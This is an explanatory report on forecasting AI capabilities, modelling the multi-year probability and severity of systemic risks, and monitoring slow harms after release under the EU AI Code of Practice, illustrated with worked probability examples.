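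Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports scores from an October 2025 leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), on which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.081, and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of about 72 per cent would score 0.081. Scores are comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions, because easy questions lower everybody's score.

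The Brier score is a poor way to compare forecasters on rare disasters. If an event has a true probability of 2 per cent, a forecaster who says 2 per cent can expect a score of 0.0196, and one who says it is impossible can expect 0.0200, so telling them apart would take a very large number of questions. A logarithmic score separates them better because it sets no limit on the penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens. Even so, a provider will usually have to judge its experts on more common events, such as whether a model reaches a tier.

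### How accurate forecasters have been

The AI Digest survey is a useful test because many of its questions resemble those a provider would ask. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. They were not a representative sample of experts. Of the 73 per cent who reported experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

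| Question | When surveyed | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
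| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of benchmark scores were good, except for Cybench. The forecasts of AI's effects on the world were much worse, which Epoch AI attributes partly to a shortage of good data to extrapolate from. Out-of-date figures explain only part of the error in the revenue forecasts. Even a respondent who knew the true starting revenue, about $6.4 billion, and expected it to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

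OpenAI's risk ratings come closest to the tiers in a Framework. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that the cyber rating would rise, 65 per cent for model autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are too few to show that the method fails. In the least accurate forecast, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, many respondents reasoned that models would struggle to invent new threats, which still seems right. But a model could also reach the higher rating by giving novices meaningful help, and respondents wrongly expected models to fall short of that too. A panel should therefore estimate each part of a tier's definition separately.

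FRI's record covers longer periods. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022 and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3 per cent, and experts at 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

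A provider cannot correct for this by making every forecast earlier, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million.

Pooling the participants' forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over that of individuals, but the pooled forecasts still did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. FRI points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such algorithms. Even so, a provider that has a usable trend should start from it and ask experts whether, and why, to depart from it.

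LEAP is newer and larger. Its *Wave 2* report (2025), on AI in science and medicine, drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as recording what these groups believe about AI and why. The panel's reports are therefore a cheap source of outside opinion for a provider, although it is too new to have a record over several years.

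Panels can now include AI systems too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with forecasting bots on the platform Metaculus. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which FRI published in July 2026, reports a similar result on another test.

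A provider could use bots to answer hundreds of forecasting questions every week, which no human panel would do. It should choose the bots by their track record, since a team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison scored 12 points below the professionals. It should also include models made by other companies, because its own model may reflect its staff's assumptions. Contests whose questions resolve within months cannot show that a bot can accurately forecast events in 2033.

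### The AI Office's plan for pooled forecasts

Each provider knows things about its own training plans that no outside panel knows. The AI Office has proposed combining the providers' knowledge. Its plan went to the Signatory Taskforce, which the Code's signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. According to the European Commission, the Taskforce's purpose is to help signatories apply the Code coherently.

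On 27 March 2026, the Taskforce discussed a plan suggested by the AI Office to ask signatories forecasting questions on the four specified risks twice a year and combine their answers anonymously. The plan also involved FRI. Signatories had doubts about the frequency and what the exercise would mean for compliance.

The AI Office does not seem to have announced a decision since. CADE's summary of the 17 July meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, does not mention pooled forecasts. For now, a signatory that wants to use pooled forecasts in its tier timelines, as the Code allows, has to arrange them itself or rely on public ones.

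There is a good case for holding two rounds a year on fast-moving capabilities. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold between half-yearly rounds and eightfold between yearly ones. Opinions about slow harms will seldom change as quickly, so a yearly round would probably be enough for them. The four specified risks include few such harms.

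The worry about compliance is harder to dismiss, because the AI Office would collect the forecasts and can also open investigations. Suppose a provider states a 10 per cent chance of reaching a cyber tier by 2028 in its Framework, but 40 per cent in the survey. The AI Office could fairly ask why. But if providers expect such questions, they will copy the Framework's figure into the survey, and the AI Office will learn nothing new. An independent body could instead collect the answers and pass on only the combined result. The AI Office would then be unable to spot inconsistencies from the survey, but it could still pursue them through the Framework itself.

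The wording of the questions also determines what a pooled figure means. If five providers each estimate a 10 per cent chance that their own models will reach a tier next year, the average is 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 41 per cent if the five chances are independent. A regulator preparing for an attack needs the second figure. The survey should therefore ask each provider about the first model from any company to reach the tier, as well as about its own models.

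### Sharing forecasts without sharing plans

EU competition law limits what providers can tell one another. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, which can include exchanges of sensitive information. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors could be enough to establish a concerted practice. An exchange can be unlawful even if a public authority invited it.

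A company's forecast about its own models can reveal when it expects to release a better one. If a provider learned that none of its rivals expected a major advance before 2029, it might feel free to slow its own research.

Combining the answers greatly reduces this danger but does not remove it, because few signatories make models with systemic risk, so the pool would be small. Suppose three providers answer 5, 10 and 40 per cent, and the survey reports the mean. The provider that answered 40 can work out that the other two answers add up to 15. If it gives the same answer six months later and the mean has risen to 25 per cent, the other two answers now add up to 35, so at least one rival must expect much faster progress than before.

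The organiser can make this subtraction much harder by requiring a minimum number of answers, reporting broad bands such as "10 to 25 per cent", and mixing in outside forecasters. It can also delay publication, although an old forecast is less useful as a warning. Providers should send their answers directly to the organiser and never discuss them at Taskforce meetings. Recital (d) of the Code protects commercially confidential information that signatories give the AI Office, but not what competitors tell each other.

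### Interested answers and shared mistakes

Providers also have incentives to bias their forecasts. Predicting that a dangerous capability will arrive late postpones the cost of safeguards, while predicting that it will arrive early may impress investors. Taking the median protects against one biased provider, but not against a majority biased in the same direction. Comparing the providers' forecasts with those of an outside panel is a better check. If providers predict 2030 and independent forecasters predict 2027, the AI Office can ask for the evidence behind the later date.

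Companies do not always hide bad news. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected AI developers to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the respondents' forecasts were too low.

Scoring gives providers some reason to be honest, but only once a question has resolved, and few questions that look several years ahead have resolved. FRI's next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Providers also can't simply trust whoever has been most accurate so far, since FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

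Reciprocal scoring is a partial remedy that rewards forecasters now for predicting what another skilled group will say about a question about the distant future. It encourages careful work, but it can reward people for following the crowd. FRI says it is still developing methods to reward truthful long-run forecasts.

A provider can do more by linking the distant harm to a nearer event. Suppose a panel gives a 20 per cent chance that a third of the EU's local newsrooms will close by the end of 2028. It puts the chance of serious harm to elections by 2033 at 30 per cent if they close and 5 per cent if they don't. The overall chance of harm is then 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5, or 10 per cent. At the end of 2028, the provider can score the newsroom forecast and change the overall estimate to 30 or 5 per cent, unless the panel has learned something else in the meantime. The two conditional figures remain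 untested, but readers can see how much the overall estimate depends on them.

Shared assumptions are probably the most serious weakness of pooling among providers. Their staff read the same papers, move between the same companies and use similar methods, so their errors will tend to go in the same direction. If the errors of *n* forecasters are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, the pool is worth this many independent forecasters:

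effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If providers' forecast errors have a correlation of 0.6, five providers are equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters, and 20 would be equivalent to only 1.6. With a correlation of 0.2, five are equivalent to 2.8. Recruiting people who think differently therefore helps much more than recruiting more people, and a panel on political information might gain more from one local newspaper editor than from a sixth AI company.

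## Estimating probability and severity over several years

A panel can estimate one step of a scenario, such as the chance that a third of local newsrooms close, but the Code requires an estimate for the whole harm. The provider therefore needs a model of how the steps combine and, when the assessment covers several years, how each step changes from year to year. A provider used to 12-month assessments can easily overlook this yearly change, which can matter more than everything else in the model.

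### What Measures 3.3 and 3.4 require

Under Measure 3.3 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory models each systemic risk by specifying the pathways through which it might materialise, and must build on the scenarios it has already written. Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a score such as "moderate", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high impact", or ranges of percentages and euros, so the Code's wording does not require numbers.

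CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the steps inform one another. Findings from the modelling should therefore also inform the design of tests. If a model of hospital attacks shows that the outcome depends on whether criminals can destroy the backups, the provider should test its AI on that task. A test score is still not a risk estimate. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, edited by Fernandez Llorca and colleagues, Joaquin Vanschoren points out that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a less capable model can be dangerous too.

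Both measures call for methods that are at least state of the art, but experts have not agreed on what those are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus. A signatory should therefore record why it chose its method. Measure 10.1 already requires it to keep such justifications.

### Hazard rates and cumulative probability

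Suppose a provider is assessing the risk that criminals use its models to shut down hospital computers in at least three member states for a week. It thinks the chance of this in the coming year is 1 per cent. That figure is a hazard rate, the probability that a harm occurs in a given period if it has not occurred before. The probability over several years follows from the hazard rate in each:

probability of harm within *n* years = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

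Each term in brackets is the chance of getting through one more year without the harm. Multiplying the terms gives the chance of getting through all the years without it, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that the harm happens at some point. The table compares a hazard that stays at 1 per cent with one that doubles every year.

| Year | Constant hazard | Cumulative probability | Doubling hazard | Cumulative probability |
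|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1% | 3.0% | 4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 1% | 3.9% | 8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 16% | 28.0% |

The annual probability of an attack might stay at 1 per cent, or it might start at 1 per cent and double every year. A 12-month assessment gives 1 per cent in both cases, although the five-year risk is almost six times as high if the probability doubles. Repeating the assessment every year would eventually reveal the growth, but only if the provider measures something that grows with the risk. If the provider initially thinks the two paths equally likely, three years without an attack lower the probability of the doubling path only from 50 to 49 per cent. By then, the probability of an attack in the coming year is 8 per cent on that path and 1 per cent on the other.

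As with adoption, the provider must say when and why the doubling stops, because the hazard would otherwise reach an impossible 128 per cent in the eighth year.

For a sudden harm, a provider can use the tier timeline to estimate how the hazard changes over time. Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent a year until a model crosses the next cyber tier and 8 per cent a year afterwards. The five-year probability is 29 per cent if the crossing happens at the end of the first year, and 18 per cent if it happens at the end of the third. A provider that gives the early date a 40 per cent chance and the later one 60 per cent would estimate a five-year probability of about 22 per cent.

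The formula suits harms that either happen or do not. When a harm can happen repeatedly, the expected number of events is also worth reporting. The formula fits accumulative harms badly because they develop gradually, as when a profession loses its skills. For these harms, the provider can set a level, such as 40,000 caseworkers without the skill, and estimate the probability of exceeding it by a given date.

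### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree is the simplest way to derive the 1 per cent. The analyst starts with an initiating event, maps what could happen next and gives each branch a probability. Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year. In 20 per cent of attempts, they break into a supplier that serves hospitals in several countries. In 10 per cent of those break-ins, they reach the hospitals undetected, and in 2.5 per cent of the cases where they get that far, they destroy the backups. Each attempt therefore has a 0.05 per cent chance of succeeding at every step, and 20 attempts give a probability of about 1 per cent a year.

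In the tree, a hazard could also double every year without a large change in any one factor. If AI raises the number of attempts and each of the three probabilities by only 19 per cent a year, the expected number of successful attacks doubles annually.

A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR. Say a hospital has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of losing its systems to an attack and, independently, a 3 per cent chance of losing them to a faulty software update. The chance of losing them either way is 5 + 3 − 0.15, or 7.85 per cent, where 0.15 per cent is the chance of both happening. Patients come to harm only if the staff also cannot work safely on paper. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they cannot, the chance of harm that year is about 1.6 per cent.

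Fault trees are useful for long-term work because they can show how a gradual change affects the risk from a sudden event. For example, an attack that disables a hospital's systems might harm patients only if staff cannot work on paper. If growing dependence on AI raises the chance that they cannot from 20 to 60 per cent over five years, the risk to patients triples, even though the attackers are no more capable.

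Both methods come from engineering. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use them on a large scale, to estimate the probability of a nuclear catastrophe. They work well when engineers can list the ways in which a machine fails. A general-purpose model operates in open-ended settings, so the list is never complete, and the total leaves out any path that nobody has drawn.

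Analysts also tend to multiply the probabilities as if the steps were independent. For an attack with three steps that each succeed 20 per cent of the time on average, this gives a 0.8 per cent chance of success. But suppose a fifth of the attackers have a stolen model without safeguards and succeed at each step 80 per cent of the time, while the rest succeed 5 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still 20 per cent, but about 10 per cent of attacks now succeed, nearly 13 times as many. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of dependence likely, because a model that is good at writing malware will probably be good at evading detection too.

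### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation

A Bayesian network can represent the stolen model directly. It is a diagram in which each uncertain fact is a node and arrows show which facts affect others. The analyst gives each node a table of probabilities that depend on the state of the nodes pointing to it. Here, a node for "attacker has an unrestricted model" would point to all three steps.

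Analysts can use the network to estimate the probability of the harm and update it as evidence arrives. If investigators learn that an attacker has completed the first step, the probability that this attacker has the stolen model rises from 20 to 80 per cent. The probability that the attacker will complete the other two steps is then about 51 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the steps were assumed to be independent.

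The tables soon become unmanageable, because a node that depends on ten yes-or-no facts needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, such as attacks that lead to better defences, which lead to different attacks. The analyst can represent the loop by copying the network for each year and drawing arrows from one year to the next, but a model with ten inputs then has 50 over five years.

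Monte Carlo simulation deals with uncertainty about the inputs. The analyst gives each input a range instead of a single value, and a computer draws one value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a distribution, from which the provider can read a median, a mean or the chance of exceeding some level of harm. The method can be added to any of the other models, but it does not correct their errors. If the tree leaves out a path, every run will leave it out too. If the computer draws each input separately when the inputs move together, the range of results will usually be too narrow.

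### Models for feedback and cascades

A system-dynamics model tracks quantities that rise and fall over time, called stocks, and the flows that change them. The caseworker example from the scoping step is a small model of this kind. In it, about 41,000 people lack a skill after five years, and 24,000 still lack it five years after the provider withdraws the AI model.

If there are 100,000 caseworkers, and they relearn the skill more slowly as fewer colleagues are left to teach it, about 43,000 lack the skill after five years, hardly more than without this feedback. Five years after withdrawal, though, about 31,000 lack it, compared with 24,000 without the feedback. The main weakness of such models is that two versions can fit the data almost equally well while the harm is building up but give very different estimates of the recovery, which is what the provider most needs to know. The provider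 should therefore run both versions and look for evidence on retraining from other professions.

An agent-based model simulates individual people or organisations, each with rules for reacting to the others. Running it many times shows what happens to the whole population, including cascades that averages hide. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 public agencies closes its training programme once a set number of others have closed theirs. That number is zero for the first agency, one for the second, two for the third, and so on, so all 100 programmes close. If the second agency instead waits for two others, only the first agency's programme closes, although the two populations are almost identical.

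That sensitivity is realistic, since institutions copy one another, but nobody has measured the thresholds of real agencies. An agent-based model is therefore more useful for showing that a cascade is possible, and what might stop it, than for estimating its probability.

### What the published studies have estimated

The most detailed public attempt to put numbers on a systemic risk comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each estimates the expected loss in a year:

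expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Because the four factors multiply, modest increases in each can greatly increase the expected loss. If AI raised each factor by half, the expected loss would be about five times as high.

The researchers first estimated the loss in a world where AI gave attackers no real help, using past incidents and threat reports. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, ransomware against small firms, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part in two rounds with a discussion in between, each giving 50 estimates per round. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. They combined the answers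 in a Bayesian network and ran Monte Carlo simulations, drawing all the factors in a run from the same expert so that each run reflected one expert's views.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. Losses fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the model had narrowed some very lopsided ranges, which lowers the average even if the risk has not changed. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces these risks.

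The comparison between people and the language model is probably the most useful result for a provider. The model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, and the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing. A provider that uses AI estimators to save money should at least have people answer the questions about quantities.

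The study is less informative about the level of risk. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so it does not account for the provider's safeguards. The baseline data are patchy because victims and criminals both have reasons not to report attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that systematic data on AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail remain limited. AI capabilities have also improved since the study, with the best Cybench score rising from 55 per cent to 82 per cent by the end of 2025. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

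The study estimates what a year's losses might be at a given level of capability, but does not forecast when that level will arrive. A provider could take the dates from its tier timeline and the losses from a model like this one. It would also have to revise the rest of the model, because defences, ransom payments and criminal tactics change from year to year. Jackson and colleagues doubt that one representative attack path can cover even a year's risks, "let alone a multi-year forecast".

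They also describe two other approaches. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that uses fault and event trees, to AI. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, affordances and areas of impact, and trace paths forwards to the harm and backwards from it. They consider harms that could arise from the system's competence as well as its incompetence. The result is a report card that gives risk bands and states the assumptions behind them, which is well suited to harms with little data. An earlier framework by Jackson and colleagues uses Bayesian networks, with defences included as nodes, to estimate the probability that a cyber threat crosses a set threshold.

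All this work is strongest on cyber attacks, where analysts have agreed on a list of the steps attackers take. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control, harmful manipulation or chemical and biological weapons, and they do not cover labour displacement or bias. A provider assessing slow harms will have to build most of the risk model itself.

### Measuring severity

Murray and colleagues express all nine risks in US dollars, which makes them easy to compare. They acknowledge that cyber attacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, including deaths. A dollar figure probably captures most of the damage from phishing, but it does not do so for an attack on hospitals, where a provider should also estimate deaths, days of delayed treatment and the number of patients whose records leak.

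Some harms cannot be measured in money. If a model leads welfare agencies to unlawfully refuse benefits to 50,000 people from one ethnic group, a provider could add up the unpaid benefits, but that would miss most of what is wrong. Putting a price on the discrimination would also let the provider weigh it against €100 million in administrative savings, as if enough savings could make it acceptable. Harms to rights are better reported separately, with the number of people affected, the seriousness of the interference, and whether and how soon victims can get a remedy. This makes risks harder to rank, but a single total would still depend on a value judgement, contained in the rate used to convert harms into money, where few readers would look for it.

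#### Rare extreme losses

Averages can mislead even when money is the right unit. Suppose a successful hospital attack usually costs €2 billion but has a 5 per cent chance of costing €40 billion. The average is €3.9 billion, and just over half of it comes from the €40 billion case. If the chance of an attack within five years is 28 per cent, the expected loss is about €1.1 billion, although the actual loss would be zero, €2 billion or €40 billion. The provider should also report the 1.4 per cent chance of losing €40 billion.

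The largest possible loss is often the hardest figure to bound. Suppose the chance of exceeding a given loss halves each time that loss doubles. Losses between €1 million and €2 million then contribute as much to the expected loss as those between €1 billion and €2 billion. If losses start at €1 million, raising the largest possible loss from €1 billion to €1 trillion doubles the expected loss, even though no one may ever have seen a loss of that size. An assessor should state the upper limit and the reason for it.

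Murray and colleagues found signs of such a tail. The experts' average estimate of total risk in the scenario they assessed was above the middle half of the distribution, and the extremes grew as the assumed AI became more capable. The language model's answers did not follow this pattern, which is another reason not to rely on it to estimate severity.

#### Irreversible harm

Severity depends on how long a harm lasts as well as how bad it is at its peak. In the simpler caseworker example, the harm totals 500,000 person-years without the skill, but only about 131,000 of those fall in the five years when the model is on the market. An assessment that ended when the model was withdrawn would miss almost three quarters of the harm. If nine tenths of people regained the skill each year instead of one tenth, the same assessment would miss about 2 per cent.

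Some harms are permanent. For example, nobody can make leaked medical records secret again, even after the hospital rebuilds its systems. For permanent harms, the provider should state that recovery is unlikely, because any estimate of total harm depends on an arbitrary end date.

#### Whether later harms should count for less

Economists usually give future costs less weight by discounting them at a yearly rate. At 3 per cent, a loss of €1 billion ten years from now counts as €744 million today, and at 7 per cent as €508 million. The Act's definition of risk combines the probability and severity of harm without reference to its date, and Measure 3.4 does not address discounting. A provider that discounts therefore has to justify doing so.

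It is difficult to see why an injury in 2033 should matter less than the same injury in 2027 simply because it happens later. People have decent reasons to discount money, since they can invest it in the meantime and a lost euro will hurt them less if they grow richer, but neither reason carries over easily to a death or a stolen election. The hazard rates already include the uncertainty of the distant future, so a provider that also discounts for it counts it twice. The scenario should likewise include the chance that someone will find a remedy in time, so discounting for that would also count it twice.

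It is sensible to show undiscounted harms for each year and to discount only the financial ones, in a separate line. Discounting matters less over five or ten years than in climate policy, where the damage may be a century away. A discount rate of 3 per cent reduces a loss ten years away by about a quarter, which is less than the margin of error in most long-term estimates.

### A sensitivity analysis of the hospital example

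In a sensitivity analysis, the provider changes the inputs to see how far the answer moves. The hospital estimate of 28 per cent rests on a starting hazard of 1 per cent and a hazard that doubles every year. Suppose the provider considers starting values from 0.5 to 2 per cent plausible, and yearly growth from 1.5 to 2.5 times. These are the five-year probabilities:

| Hazard in year 1 | Grows 1.5 times a year | Doubles every year | Grows 2.5 times a year |
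|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 15% | 29% |
| 1% | 13% | 28% | 53% |
| 2% | 24% | 51% | 88% |

The estimated probability over several years could be anywhere from 6 to 88 per cent, depending on the starting hazard and its growth. The estimate is more sensitive to growth. Raising growth by a quarter, from 2 to 2.5, increases the estimate slightly more than doubling the starting hazard does. A 12-month assessment depends only on the starting hazard, so a company that has always assessed short periods has probably spent its research budget on measuring that, although growth matters more over several years.

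If all nine cells are equally likely, the average is 34 per cent, which is higher than the middle cell because the high values are further from it than the low values are. In a case like this, a provider that puts its best guess for each input into the formula will therefore tend to understate the risk.

The estimate also depends on when the hazard grows. If the doubling begins a year later, the central estimate falls from 28 to 15 per cent. It falls to 14 per cent if the hazard stops growing after the third year, and to 16 per cent if a new safeguard halves the hazard from the third year onwards. An error of one year in the tier timeline can therefore change the estimate about as much as such a safeguard would.

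Changing one input at a time would have missed the corners of the table, where two errors shift the result in the same direction. A full table is impossible with ten inputs, so the provider uses Monte Carlo simulation instead and can then check which inputs account for most of the spread in the results. Jackson and colleagues suggest also checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. If they do, the model is at least internally consistent, though it may still be inaccurate.

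### The dispute over false precision

One could object that estimating a range as wide as 6 to 88 per cent is pointless, or worse, that readers will remember the 28 per cent and forget the range. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe feared that detailed models built on thin evidence would give "a false sense of accuracy". The usual way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods, but this is impossible for catastrophes that have not occurred. Murray and colleagues note that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment over time, but those industries could specify most of their failures in advance.

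Verbal ratings rest on the same guesses as numerical estimates but leave them unstated. One assessor may write "unlikely" to mean a 2 per cent chance per year, while another means 20 per cent. Over five years, those chances grow to about 10 per cent and 67 per cent, yet the two assessors may sign the same report without discovering that they disagree. Murray and colleagues publish their figures so that other experts can find exactly where their estimates differ.

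For a horizon of several years, the reply is the stronger argument. An assessor cannot calculate how a risk described only as "unlikely" accumulates over five years, or what it becomes if it doubles every year. Using only words therefore means either ignoring the accumulation or doing the arithmetic without showing it. However, the objection is right about how to present the result. "Between 5 and 90 per cent, most likely around 30" summarises the hospital table honestly, whereas "28.0 per cent" would imply too much precision. For harms to rights and other cases where even a rough range would be invented, a verbal rating is reasonable if the assessor explains what would raise or lower it.

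The precision a provider needs also depends on the decision it is making. Suppose one risk model estimates the expected loss from hospital attacks at €40 million a year and another, built on different assumptions, estimates it at €400 million. If protecting backups prevents more harm than screening new customers under both, the provider can start on the backups without knowing which total is right. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is harder because it depends on the size of the total. Any total is also likely to be too low in one respect, since it covers only the scenarios someone thought to model.

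## Monitoring slow and cumulative effects after release

An estimate of harm over several years depends heavily on how fast the harm grows and how slowly people recover from it. At release, a provider can often only guess at both, but monitoring can replace those guesses with measurements. To monitor a slow harm, the provider has to detect a small difference between what is happening to people and what would have happened without the model, whereas for a sudden harm, such as an attack on hospitals, it mainly has to notice an event.

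### What the methods in Measure 3.5 can reveal

Measure 3.5 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires "appropriate" monitoring and lists 11 example methods, which signatories must take into account but need not all use. It calls for information about a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or effects". Read literally, the "and/or" lets a signatory study only the model and not the people who use it. That would be hard to defend for a slow harm, because the monitoring has to help show whether the risk is still acceptable, and the harm can grow while the model stays the same.

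| Method | What it reveals best | Why it can miss slow harms |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Faults that annoy people | Someone who is losing a skill may be delighted with the product |
| Incident forms and anonymous reporting channels | Sudden harms | Somebody has to notice an event and connect it with the model |
| Bug bounties, community tests and leaderboards | Flaws and new capabilities | They test the model, not its users |
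| Watching malware, public forums and social media | Misuse, and early complaints about dependence | People who post are not typical users |
| Privacy-preserving usage analysis | Harms that grow with use | It shows what people do with the model, not what they can do without it |
| Regular talks with affected groups | First signs of accumulative harm | They give examples but no rates |
| Outside research | Accumulative harms | It takes years and depends on access to people and data |

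These methods work better together. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), for example, looked for changes in people's social media posts and then used interviews to interpret those changes.

The Signatory Taskforce discussed usage analysis on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office explained how providers can use it to support post-market monitoring and systemic risk assessment, and that the information could complement pre-release evaluations. Signatories still have to choose what to measure and for how long.

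In Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A provider assessing reliance on AI for political information needs these figures, but it also needs to know how many people have such conversations. If every user had 20 conversations a month and those about elections or voting were spread at random, about a tenth of users would have at least one each month. The share would be far smaller if a few users accounted for most of them.

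Usage data are least informative about skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that finished work doesn't show whether a learner practised a task or let an AI tool do it. Any resulting lack of skill may become apparent only years later, when the person has to work without the tool.

### Baselines and panels

To measure whether people have lost a skill, a provider needs to know how good they were before the model's release, and this baseline can't be reconstructed later. In the welfare agency example, the agency could ask 400 caseworkers to decide 30 test cases without AI in late 2026, before the release, and repeat the exercise every year until 2033 with new cases of equal difficulty.

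The agency should follow the same caseworkers, including those who change jobs, because a new sample each year could not show why the average score fell. Suppose the average drops from 80 to 72 per cent. If the caseworkers who stayed still score 80, the agency has lost its experienced staff and needs to recruit. If their own scores have fallen to 72, it needs to retrain them.

Monitoring needs a comparison group as well as a baseline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a disputed study of experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, the rate at which they detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. But the study included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two related measures did not significantly decline. The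 result justifies further investigation but does not establish that the doctors lost skill.

Short experiments have a comparison group but are too brief to show slow or cumulative effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to AI during arithmetic and reading tasks did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews similar experiments with school students and programmers and cautions that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. One study it reviews found no later decline. For a provider, the most useful part of these experiments is the method of taking the AI away for an hour and measuring what people can do without it.

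### Staggered roll-outs as natural experiments

When people start using AI at different times, researchers can compare those who have started with those who have not, usually through difference-in-differences. Suppose agencies that adopt a model in 2027 see their caseworkers' unaided scores fall from 80 to 70 per cent by the end of 2028, while scores at agencies that have not adopted it fall from 82 to 79 per cent. The estimated effect is a loss of 7 percentage points (10 − 3). The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the model, so researchers check whether their trends matched before adoption.

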